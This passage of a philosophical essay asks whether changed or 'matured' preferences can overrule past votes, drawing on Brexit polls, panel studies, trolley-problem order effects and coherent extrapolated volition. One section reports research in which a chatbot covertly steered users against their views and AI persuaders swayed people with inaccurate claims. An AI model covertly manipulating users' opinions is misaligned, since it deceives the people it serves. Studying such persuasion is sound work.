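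People can also regret a decision without wanting to reverse it, as someone may regret selling a house but not want to buy it back at today's price. YouGov found that 55% of Britons supported rejoining the EU in principle, but only 35% did if Britain had to give up its old exemptions from EU policies, such as the one that let it keep the pound. Full Fact reports a November 2026 YouGov poll in which 40% supported and 41% opposed rejoining without the exemptions and the old budget discount. The most popular choice may be one that wasn't on the ballot in 2016, a closer relationship with the EU without rejoining it, its single market or its customs union. YouGov (2026) found 73% in favour of this in September.

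Persuasion tested how firm the new opinions were by showing people the likely trade-offs and the attacks that opponents of rejoining would make. Average support for rejoining fell from 64% to 52%. Any commitment to the euro lowered support by 7 or 8 points, even when people also saw factual replies. Among people who had voted Leave, the test seemed to cancel or reverse the movement towards the EU since 2016, so that the majority for rejoining depended on changes in who made up the electorate.

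This makes it uncertain whether the Leave voters who switched have changed their informed preference. An informed voter should know the trade-offs, so an answer that ignores them is poor evidence of that preference. But the test also used hostile slogans, and a voter swayed by a slogan is no better informed. Some may also have switched because the world changed. Eunews reports that 63% of Britons would now put relations with Europe ahead of relations with the United States, which they see as less reliable under Donald Trump. A Leave voter could want to rejoin for that reason and still think Leave was the right choice in 2016.

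### How rarely adults change their minds for good

Most polls use a new sample of people each time. Researchers can group the answers by year of birth and follow each generation, but they can't see which individuals changed. They can ask people how they voted years ago, though some will misremember a vote they no longer agree with. In a *panel survey*, researchers interview the same people several times, so they can see who changed without relying on memories of old votes.

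When people in a panel survey change their answer between interviews, their views may not have changed lastingly. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared two explanations for changed answers in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. According to *active updating*, people revise their views when they learn something new and keep the revised view until they learn something else. According to *settled dispositions*, people form their outlook early in life, and their answers vary around it from one interview to the next.

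Three interviews are enough to tell a lasting change of mind from temporary variation. Suppose a woman rates her support for the death penalty at 2 out of 7 in 2006 and 6 in 2008. If she has changed her mind for good, the best guess for 2010 is about 6. If both answers were temporary departures from a settled view, they are equally good guides to that view, so the best guess is their average, about 4.

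Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed panels of people three times between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but somewhat favored settled dispositions. Most changes in people's answers didn't last, and lasting changes were more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley applied a different statistical model to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people had settled before adulthood. The participants in Dallas fit this pattern, since they had largely gone back to their old opinions ten months later.

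But each person in these panels took part for only four years, which is too short to rule out slow change. If 1% of people changed their minds permanently every year, a four-year panel would find only about 4% who had changed, but over the 35 years between the Irish referendums, 30% would. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, points out that longer panels have found attitude changes after major life events, and uses six such panels to develop a model in which early influences leave room for later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much.

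Americans' views on same-sex marriage changed too quickly for generational replacement to explain most of the change. In the General Social Survey, support rose from about 11% in 1988 to 46% in 2010. In a 2012 article, the sociologist Dawn Baunach found that this change came mainly from shifting views within generations, and secondarily from replacement. Pew Research Center surveys also show a shift within one generation, with support among baby boomers rising from 32% in 2001 to 56% in 2017.

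Kellner says in a comment under his October article that support for gay rights grew largely because older people with traditional views died. His explanation may be true of some questions in Britain, but it doesn't fit American opinion on same-sex marriage.

In 2013, Pew also asked people who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds. About a third said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had become more open, thought about it more or grown older, which is close to what the outgrowing view would predict. These are people's own explanations, and some may have followed a change in the opinions around them. But they regarded the change as their own, which we can't say of someone who still opposed same-sex marriage when they died in 1995.

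### Growing older and growing more conservative

If people changed steadily as they aged, we could use older people's views as a guide to what the young will want. The political scientists Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing tested the familiar saying that people become more conservative with age. They used a panel that began with American high-school students and their parents in 1965 and followed the students until they were about 50. They found that most people's politics stayed much the same, according to *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time* (Gayman, 2019). Among those who did change, liberals were more likely to become conservatives than the other way round, so the saying has some truth but greatly exaggerates the change.

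The economist Sam Peltzman found a larger shift when he studied how people labelled themselves politically in the General Social Survey from 1974 to 2018, according to Chicago Booth's *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider*. Young people leaned liberal, but the balance had tipped towards conservative by about the age of 45, and it kept moving that way until retirement. He compared different samples from the same generation rather than following the same individuals, so he could estimate how a generation's average moved but not how many of its members had changed.

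On particular issues, older people have sometimes moved the other way. Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age* reports a study by the sociologist Nicholas Danigelis and colleagues, who found that older people's views on race relations and the civil liberties of communists had shifted in a liberal direction more than younger people's had. Danigelis thought this was because older people had started with more negative views and so had more room to change.

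Both findings can be true, because people call themselves liberal or conservative partly by comparing themselves with others. A woman who supported interracial marriage in 1974 might have called herself a liberal. By 2018 she might have become a little more tolerant on every question about race, yet called herself a conservative because younger people had moved further. Someone who looked only at her change of label would wrongly conclude that she had turned against her old views.

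Neither study offers much basis for predicting a person's mature politics from their age. The average drift in the panel is small, and on some issues it goes in the opposite direction. Older people have also lived through different events than the young will, so today's 70-year-olds may be a poor guide to what today's 20-year-olds will think at 70.

### Successors and the voters they replaced

An electorate can move in the opposite direction from the voters who remain in it. Suppose 30% of voters are replaced over twenty years, 70% of those who die had voted conservative, and 30% of the newcomers do. Among the survivors, support for the conservatives rises by 5 points. Replacement lowers the conservative share of the total vote by 12 points and the survivors' shift raises it by 3.5, so it falls by 8.5 points overall. Someone comparing only the two election results could wrongly conclude that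 the original voters had become less likely to vote conservative as they aged.

A later vote is therefore evidence of what the earlier voters would have wanted only to the extent that people who voted both times changed their minds. The Swiss reversal is fairly good evidence, because so many of the men who had refused women the vote were still alive when the result changed. The Irish reversal is much weaker evidence, because most of the older voters in 2018 still opposed lifting the ban. Kellner argues that reversing Brexit is no longer undemocratic, because most of the surviving 2016 voters had chosen Remain. This argument is about who should decide now, and it does not require any Leave voters to have changed their minds.

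A defender of the outgrowing view could reply that the young Irish voters of 2018 may show how the voters of 1983 would have thought if they had gone to the same schools and heard the same arguments. But this comparison relies on the same assumption as the informed-electorate method, that one group would come to think like another in the same circumstances. If a man born in 1930 had been born in 1990 instead, he would have acquired different values along with different information. We would be describing someone else, rather than the same man after he had corrected his mistakes.

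Surviving older voters are a better test, because they kept their memories and early commitments while living in the same changing country as the young. If they still disagree with the young after decades, that counts against the claim that they would have outgrown their vote, but it doesn't refute it, because people may keep a view they formed at fifteen without re-examining it. When survivors do change their minds, we still have to ask whether they were correcting a mistake or only following everyone else.

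## Telling maturity from persuasion and drift

When a man who voted for longer prison sentences at thirty votes against them at sixty, he may have learned that they deter few burglars, met a persuasive campaigner, or drifted along with his friends. To judge whether his later view is more mature, we have to look at how he came to hold it. Four tests seem reasonable:

1. The change rests on true beliefs.
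2. The person endorses how the change came about.
3. The person would have reached the same view if the arguments had come in a different order.
4. The earlier self would have accepted the process that led to the later view.

Fred passes all four when he learns that the diamond is in box B. Political changes of mind are often harder to classify.

### Hard cases for the four tests

People can reach a well-founded view because of a false belief. Suppose the man turns against long sentences because a newspaper wrongly told him that they double the burglary rate. If he would still oppose them after reading the real research, the newspaper's error hardly matters. It seems better to ask whether he would keep his view once he knew the truth than whether he first formed it on accurate information. But a campaigner can also mislead him without saying anything false, by telling him twenty true stories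 about burglars who reformed and none about burglars who didn't. The test therefore has to cover what he hasn't heard as well as what he believes.

People usually endorse however they came to hold their present opinions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's moral views will converge, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. The United States government intensely pressured the church to give it up, and in 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may endorse the change because they think God guided it, so we would need to know whether they would still endorse it if they thought the government had caused it.

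Yudkowsky builds a version of this test into coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out what Fred wants, the procedure would determine which of his desires he wants counted. Fred could then exclude his hatred of Steve. But a man who is ashamed of his religious doubts could also exclude those, and his extrapolated self might then keep a faith he would otherwise have lost.

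The order test has the opposite problem. Someone who never listens to anybody will pass it, because he would hold the same view whatever order the arguments came in. Some orders are also better than others. A voter may not understand a study of deterrence until she has learned how researchers separate causes from coincidences. If she misreads the study because she saw it too early, her mistake doesn't count against the view she would have reached in a sensible order.

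The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience challenges the idea that the earlier self should accept the process. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, all your friends who have done it tell you that it's wonderful, but they now judge it as vampires, and you can't tell beforehand whether you would agree. Paul suggests that people can still make such choices rationally if they choose partly to find out what the new life is like.

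Suppose a woman opposes long prison sentences, has a child, and comes to support them. If she would have said before the birth that parents understand something about danger that she didn't, her later view has some authority by her earlier standards. It has much less if she would have said that new parents get frightened and forget about other people's sons. But many people would have had no opinion about how parenthood affects judgment, and then the test can't be used.

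Yudkowsky describes a more extreme case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and has to say how someone should program one. He would need years of education first. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise the future Freds who had rejected so many of his people's beliefs, and thinks that different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. But Yudkowsky also points out that today's Fred wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is. So an earlier self who can't follow the details may still be a fair judge of some outcomes.

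### Philosophers and the order of questions

Professional philosophers ought to do well on the order test, because they spend years comparing cases and looking for inconsistencies. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave versions of the trolley problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees. In these cases, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, he diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, he shoves a hiker into its path. Some participants read Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

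Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Those who read Switch first gave it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of neutral. Those who read it second gave it 4.2. The order also affected how many people rated the two acts in a pair as equally good or bad:

| | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |

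Philosophers showed about as large an effect as everyone else. The effect was no smaller among specialists in ethics, or among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Wording also affected philosophers' choices between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the question described the results as lives saved, 32% took the gamble, and when it described the same results as deaths, 79% did.

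The order effect seems to arise partly because people try to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker notices that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, so she judges it more harshly. But Rawls recommends making one's judgments fit together in his method of reflective equilibrium. A person who uses that method may end up with consistent views that still depend on which case she considered first.

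The effect may extend to general principles. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. About 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. The later study didn't find this difference, so the evidence on principles is mixed. The effect on judgments about cases is better established, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed it.

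None of this shows that political opinions are equally fragile. Few voters have thought for long about runaway boxcars, and 15 seconds is a very short time to reflect. Order also changed ratings of Push by only 0.3 points, compared with a full point for Switch. It seems to matter most where people are already torn, as many voters may be in a close referendum.

### Arguments in any order

Some critics of CEV argue that choosing the order of the arguments could convince people of almost anything, so there would be no single answer to what people would want on reflection.

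For example, suppose a voter's support for longer sentences is 50 out of 100, and each argument she hears moves her halfway towards full support or full opposition. If she hears the case for longer sentences first, her support rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5 when she hears the case against. If she hears the case against first, her support falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. The order of the same two arguments determines which side she ends up on. If the arguments keep alternating, her support never settles and eventually swings between about 33 and 67.

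The order of the arguments affects her view because she gives the latest one extra weight. If she gave each argument a fixed weight and added them up, two equally strong opposing arguments would leave her at 50 in either order. So the objection depends on how people weigh arguments, and careful people might weigh them better.

Defenders of CEV reply, roughly, that most people don't want their values to depend on the order in which they heard things, and that knowing more would include knowing about this problem. Once aware of it, people would keep reflecting until they reached stable values.

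The experiment with philosophers counts against a simple version of this reply. About 62% of them said they knew of research on how wording affects such choices, but the wording affected them as much as the others. Still, people can know that an effect exists without noticing it in themselves. Each participant read the cases in only one order, so nobody could compare her answer with the one she would have given in the other order. An extrapolation could make that comparison.

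But knowing about the problem may not solve it. If the voter learns that she could have ended up at either 37.5 or 62.5, she knows that something has gone wrong, but she doesn't know which answer to trust. She might settle on 50. She might also decide that people ought to meet burglary victims before reading any research, or that they ought to do so afterward, but that opinion could itself depend on what she had heard first.

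Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave humanity's options open where extrapolation gives widely varying results. This is a good answer to the objection that CEV would impose an arbitrary result. It also means that CEV would give no grounds for calling the original vote on such questions a mistake.

### A class on eating meat

Trolley experiments measure what people say about imaginary cases, whereas *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether a moral argument changes what people do. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a film that included footage from factory farms. The other did much the same on charitable giving. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while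 Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

The researchers then looked at students' receipts from campus restaurants. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks. Few students became vegetarians, and most of the drop came from many students eating a little less meat. In an anonymous survey, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the other.

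Schwitzgebel and colleagues can't tell what caused this change, so it's unclear whether it was a small piece of growing up. The argument may have convinced the students, or the film may have upset them. They may have been following their teaching assistants, since everyone who taught the classes on meat was a vegetarian. Students' opinions predicted their purchases only weakly, so some may have eaten less meat without changing their moral views.

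A second experiment ruled out some of these explanations. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), the teaching assistants had varied diets, and only half the students saw a film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong rose from 37% to 54%, and seeing the film made no difference to this change. Meat purchases fell again, perhaps by more among students who had seen the film. But the researchers also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

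The change does fairly well on the four tests. If the students' new view rested on accurate facts about farms, they had some reason to keep it, and most would probably have agreed beforehand that discussing an article is a fair way to change their minds. But they had all read an article arguing for one side. Although the teaching assistants raised objections in class, nobody tested what would have happened if the students had read a defence of eating meat first.

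### Changing minds on purpose

A teacher may hope that students will reach her conclusion, but a persuader chooses the conclusion in advance and looks for whatever will lead people to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which British policy positions everyone would argue for, had weeks of notice and could win cash prizes. In typed conversations that usually lasted about 15 minutes, they moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, while AI moved it by about 14. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI.

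The AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of material it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot when the claims were inaccurate. Someone who feels wiser after such a conversation may therefore sincerely endorse a change that rests on falsehoods.

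When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI persuasion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants in the Dallas deliberative poll had also largely returned to their old opinions after ten months, so we can't distinguish deliberation from persuasion just by checking whether a change in opinion fades.

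Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their existing view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21.

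The hidden arguments had little effect partly because there were so few of them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it usually wrote only a few sentences. The small effect therefore doesn't show that people had firm, well-considered opinions. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change.

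In the open conversations, the bot's arguments moved both supporters and opponents of basic income away from their original views, and supporters moved more. This makes it hard to see the changes as growth. If learning about basic income led people towards a more mature opinion, we would not expect that opinion to depend on which side they started on.

Suppose an electorate is evenly divided on basic income, and one conversation with a chatbot switches 21% of the people who hear the case against their own view. If only opponents have the conversation, support rises from 50% to 60.5%. If only supporters have it, support falls to 39.5%. If everyone has it, support stays at 50%, though about a fifth of the electorate has changed sides. Whoever runs the chatbot could choose which side wins comfortably, and neither result would show what voters would want if they grew up.

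Opinions that change this easily are weak evidence of settled values. A voter who supports basic income in the morning and opposes it after one conversation may never have had a firm view about it. But an easily changed opinion can still rest on a firm desire. Fred changes his mind as soon as someone opens the boxes, because he has wanted the diamond all along. Unlike a voter with no firm view, he couldn't then be argued back to box A. A better test of a political change of mind would be to have someone equally skilled argue the other side a week later and see whether the person changes back.

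The hidden persuasion also does badly on endorsement, since people who had used the covertly persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. If they later learned what it had been doing, many would probably want to reconsider any opinion they had picked up from it, even if everything it told them was true.

### Whether the past should have a veto

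Yudkowsky's comparison of America in 1800 and 2000 is an objection to any rule that the earlier self must approve, because the people of 1800 would have been horrified by a change that he considers an improvement. He makes the comparison while discussing whether someone should look at the result of CEV before it takes effect and answer only yes or no, a step he was not sure would be necessary. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" He thinks something in a better future is certain to shock us, and suggests that our descendants may see keeping chimpanzees in cages, or even sending children to school, as we see slavery.

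Part of the difficulty goes away if the earlier self has to approve only the process of change, not the result. An American of 1800 who hated the idea of interracial marriage might still have agreed that people should hear evidence about black people's abilities before making laws about them. If that evidence led to conclusions he disliked, he would have had less reason to complain. But many white Americans would have rejected even the process. Slave states didn't let black people testify against whites in court. Requiring the earlier self's consent would then protect the prejudice that most needs correcting.

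We may also be wrong to assume that the change was an improvement. Forethought points out that our values are the product of the process we are judging, so it's no surprise that we prefer them to the old ones. Every generation could see its own values as an improvement for the same reason. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might have more authoritarian values and consider them progress.

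The essay gives several explanations of the shift to liberal values that don't involve anyone getting wiser. The shift may have been a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way. Industrial societies may do better economically if they hold such values, or countries may have copied each other to make trade easier and war less likely. The shift also looks less like steady progress if we choose different examples. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Prison populations have grown enormously. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could see both as moral decline.

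Phil Goetz goes further in *Value evolution*, a post about CEV, arguing that there can be no evidence that morality has improved. If a whole society came to believe other values were better than its own, it would adopt them, so every society will think its present values are the best. Since people would believe in progress whatever had happened, their belief is no evidence of it. He thinks values evolve as animals do, by becoming better adapted to their surroundings, and that people usually adopt a moral advance when it suits those in power. For example, he says the northern United States turned against slavery because the short growing season there made it unprofitable.

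Readers found many errors in Goetz's history. Several tropical colonies abolished slavery before the United States did, and machines didn't pick most cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Others pointed out that people have often believed morals were getting worse, though those people may have meant that their neighbours were failing to live up to standards everyone still shared. One reader objected that CEV doesn't try to forecast future values, so Goetz could be right about history and CEV could still work.

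But Goetz is right that approving of our own values is no evidence that they are better than earlier ones. A defender of moral progress needs a standard that doesn't come from the later values alone.

### What could break the tie

Endorsement can't supply that standard, because nearly everyone who holds the later values endorses them. The test of true beliefs is more useful. Many defences of slavery relied on false claims about black people's intelligence and character. If someone supported slavery only because he believed those claims, we can call his later change of mind a correction without assuming that modern values are better. But the test wouldn't cover a slave owner who knew the claims were false and supported slavery because he wanted cheap cotton.

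The order test could also help if different societies reached the same conclusion by different routes. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Haitian slaves freed themselves in an uprising that began in 1791, and Chile declared in 1811 that no more children would be born slaves. Agreement after different histories is some evidence that the conclusion didn't depend on one lucky sequence of events. The evidence would be stronger if the routes had been independent, but Forethought notes that many countries gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to.

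The most direct way to tell maturity from persuasion or drift is to judge the change by the earlier self's standards, because they don't depend on what people came to value later. One reader of Goetz's post proposed a test with time travellers, predicting that a modern person sent to ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, while a Roman brought here would be surprised rather than horrified, and would ask how we feed everyone without slaves. If that is right, many Romans accepted slavery as a necessary evil, and learning that it wasn't necessary would have changed their minds by their own standards.

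Other readers doubted that the Roman would be so easy to please. He might be disgusted by our attitudes to religion and to women in authority. One reader gave the example of a future in which people forgive criminals and treat them kindly until they choose to obey the law. Many people today would be appalled by this, even if it demonstrably kept crime low, because they think criminals deserve to suffer.

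The burgled man might be one of them. If he wanted long sentences only to prevent burglary, he could visit that future and agree that its people had found a better way to prevent it. If he wanted them because burglars deserve four years in prison, the low crime rate would not satisfy him. He would want to know why people had stopped believing that criminals deserve punishment. He might accept the change if they had met an argument that he couldn't answer either, but not if they had merely grown up in a safe country where nobody remembered being burgled.

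## Whether grown-up preferences would agree

Two people could pass every test of maturity and still disagree. The burgled man might learn the facts, calm down, hear the arguments in several different orders and still think burglars deserve four years in prison. His neighbour might do the same and decide on two years.

Suppose a whole electorate were like this, and longer sentences won a referendum by 52% to 48%. Each vote would be perfect evidence of what that voter would want on reflection, because nobody would change sides however long they thought about it. But there would be no single outcome that the voters as a group would want if they grew up, because they would go on disagreeing. There may still be good reasons to do what the 52% want, such as giving everyone an equal say.

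This kind of disagreement is just as much a problem for the outgrowing view, which depends on mature people roughly agreeing about what they would want instead.

### Why disagreements might shrink

Yudkowsky expects mature people to agree more, partly because many disputes rest on mistakes and partly because kindly wishes add up while hatreds cancel out. The cancelling works best if the hostile groups are the same size. In a town of 100 people, two groups of 50 that each want a law against the other balance out, but a group of 80 easily beats a group of 20. When nearly everyone is hostile to the same people, as most voters are to burglars, nothing cancels. Kindly wishes can conflict too. A burglary victim's daughter may want a long sentence and the burglar's daughter a short one, both out of love for a parent.

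A large group's mature views might be easier to predict than one person's. Yudkowsky imagines forecasting with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal. Suppose each of a million people has an independent 80% chance of ending up in favour. Nobody can be sure what any one of them will conclude, but total support will almost certainly be between 79.8% and 80.2%. But if their conclusions all depend on the same unpredictable event, such as which philosopher becomes fashionable, the total is as hard to predict as any one person's view.

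### Coherence is not a majority count

Yudkowsky looks for *coherence*, which he defines as strong agreement between many extrapolated people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, but muddled opposition counts for less. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm 10% of humanity could therefore counter a muddled 60%.

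He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 slightly prefer longer sentences, 10 strongly oppose them and 30 don't care. We score the strength of each person's preference from 0 to 10, and halve the score if the preference is muddled. The 60 supporters each score 2, halved to 1 because their preferences are muddled, totalling 60. The 10 opponents each score 9, totalling 90. Longer sentences would win a referendum by 60 votes to 10, but lose this count by 60 to 90.

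The ten opponents wouldn't necessarily get what they want instead. Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, so they might be able to block longer sentences but not abolish prisons.

This rule could favour fanatics, because their wishes are often strong and clear. A man who is certain that burglars should hang would count for more than a neighbour who sees both sides. Reflection might make him less certain, but it might also give him more settled reasons for his view.

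People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to care about niceness, even after extrapolation. The selfish 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since this wouldn't hurt the 80%. They might even vote to deny the 20% a say. He calls this "a real possibility". He thinks most people do wish they were better, but describes his intuitive grounds for this as "worthless reasoning".

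Counting the strength of people's wishes solves this problem only if the majority doesn't care much. Arbital suggests that a small group of animal-rights activists could protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them. But it also considers a selfish 90% who would enjoy ruling over artificial people so much that their wishes would outweigh even those of a determined minority. In that case, it proposes rerunning the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. Like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, this exclusion needs its own moral argument, because these people have already learned and reflected as much as the procedure allows.

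Ordinary majorities can be selfish in a similar way. Voters who never expect to know a prisoner lose little by supporting cruel prison conditions. Learning more about prisons will change their votes only if they care about prisoners, or come to care about them.

### Close in daily life, far apart in politics

In *CEV*, a post on coherence versus extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong argues that the more we extrapolate people's wishes, the less those wishes will agree. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible. We could predict little from their beliefs about whether they are rude or kind to the people they meet, but much more about how they vote and which charities they support. Their beliefs would matter most if each had complete power to redesign the world, and almost every one of their ideal worlds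 would be hellish for the others.

Armstrong calls thinking about everyday choices *near mode* and thinking about distant or abstract ones *far mode*. CEV asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and he expects their answers to come mainly from far mode, where people disagree most. Voting falls between the two. Two neighbours might treat a boy who stole a bicycle in much the same way but vote for opposite prison policies, and disagree even more about the ideal society.

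One commenter replied that society makes people behave alike, but that their values converge much more slowly, if at all. If so, the neighbours' similar treatment of the boy may only hide how much they disagree. Another reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that CEV would work out what a Christian would choose if he expected the same consequences as a much better-informed AI, rather than just tell him that God doesn't exist and record his angry answer. This would mostly replace abstract ideals with concrete situations. The writer admitted that he hadn't explicitly formulated the issue when he proposed CEV and was still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

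This reply works well for voters who have never pictured what they are voting for. Someone who demands twenty years for burglary may settle for three when he thinks about a particular nineteen-year-old. But two judges who have each sentenced hundreds of burglars can picture the results well and still disagree.

Armstrong would rather combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards, but a compromise doesn't preserve the reasons behind it. Suppose one voter wants four-year sentences only to prevent burglary, and another wants two-year sentences because she thinks that is what burglars deserve. They might compromise on three years. If they then learn that long sentences prevent very little burglary, the first voter might drop to one year, and the new compromise would be a year and a half. We can work this out only if we know what each of them wanted and why, so we have to extrapolate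 each person's wishes before combining them.

### Ten metres and a hundred miles

Forethought's essay on convergence, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives another reason to doubt that mature people would agree. Two people who start in the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles in even slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have done so little moral reflection that we are still in the first ten metres, so moral views that are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection.

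Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. People's moral views look fairly similar at present.
2. Much of this similarity comes from social pressure to conform, and from wanting the same useful things for different purposes.
3. People have done very little moral reflection.
4. If they did much more, their different starting points and methods would take them in different directions, and nothing would draw them back together.

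Conclusion: the present similarity is weak evidence that their mature views would agree.

Good health illustrates the second premise. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. If they could redesign people's lives completely, the first might aim for endless bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the second would consider a waste.

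The essay illustrates its argument with a diagram of *random walks*, in which each step goes in a random direction. The table below shows how far apart two people would typically be if they started together and took one-metre steps in three kinds of walk. In the first, they walk in straight lines 10 degrees apart. In the second, each chooses a random direction for every step. The third is the same, except that before each step they go back a tenth of the way to where they started.

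| | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 17 m | 1,743 m |
| Random walks | 14 m | 141 m |
| Random walks with a pull back | 3 m | 3 m |

After *n* steps, the ordinary random walkers are typically about √(2*n*) metres apart, so the distance keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Even a modest pull towards a shared point would soon stop this growth. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, that reflection has no such pull.

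People's values could also settle at several different points rather than one. An unsigned working draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, distinguishes this kind of *path dependence* from a random walk. A society's early conditions help us predict its final values under path dependence, but not under a random walk.

If reflection were a true random walk, today's majority would be almost no evidence of what the mature majority would be. After a long enough walk, about half of voters would be on each side of a question, however many started there. In the switching model, both switching rates would be one half, and a 65% majority would shrink to 50%.

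Reflection doesn't look random in the experiments, at least over short periods. People who read the research on deterrence became less willing to double sentences, and the parties in Dallas mostly moved closer together. New facts can move people who share a goal towards the same answer. But the like-minded groups in Colorado moved further apart, and the order of the questions affected even philosophers who specialised in ethics. So a random walk doesn't describe well how people respond to evidence about whether prison works, but it may better describe how they choose between principles when no evidence can settle the matter.

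People also don't reflect alone. If they grew up together, as Yudkowsky proposes, their preferences would stay close however they changed. But social pressure rather than good arguments might keep them close, and then their agreement wouldn't show that their preferences were changing for the better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to make the future nearly as good as it could be. Even two people who both want as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain could have them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open questions *free parameters*. Elections require much less agreement. Voters in a referendum only choose a side on one question, and people with very different views may still choose the same side.

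They also imagine ranking improvements to the world by priority under two different moral views. Both lists might start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and differ only much further down. So their argument gives good reason to doubt that people would agree on an ideal world, but less reason to doubt that they would agree to end hunger.

### What agreement would prove

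If mature people did agree, what we could conclude from that would depend partly on whether there are moral truths for them to discover. *Moral realists* think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants or believes. *Anti-realists* deny this.

For a realist, agreement could be evidence of the truth, as when several laboratories independently get the same result. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a historical tendency for moral views to converge is not enough to defend realism, because people may converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational argument. So we need to know why they converged. If several countries shortened prison sentences because their prisons were too expensive, their agreement is no evidence that shorter sentences are just.

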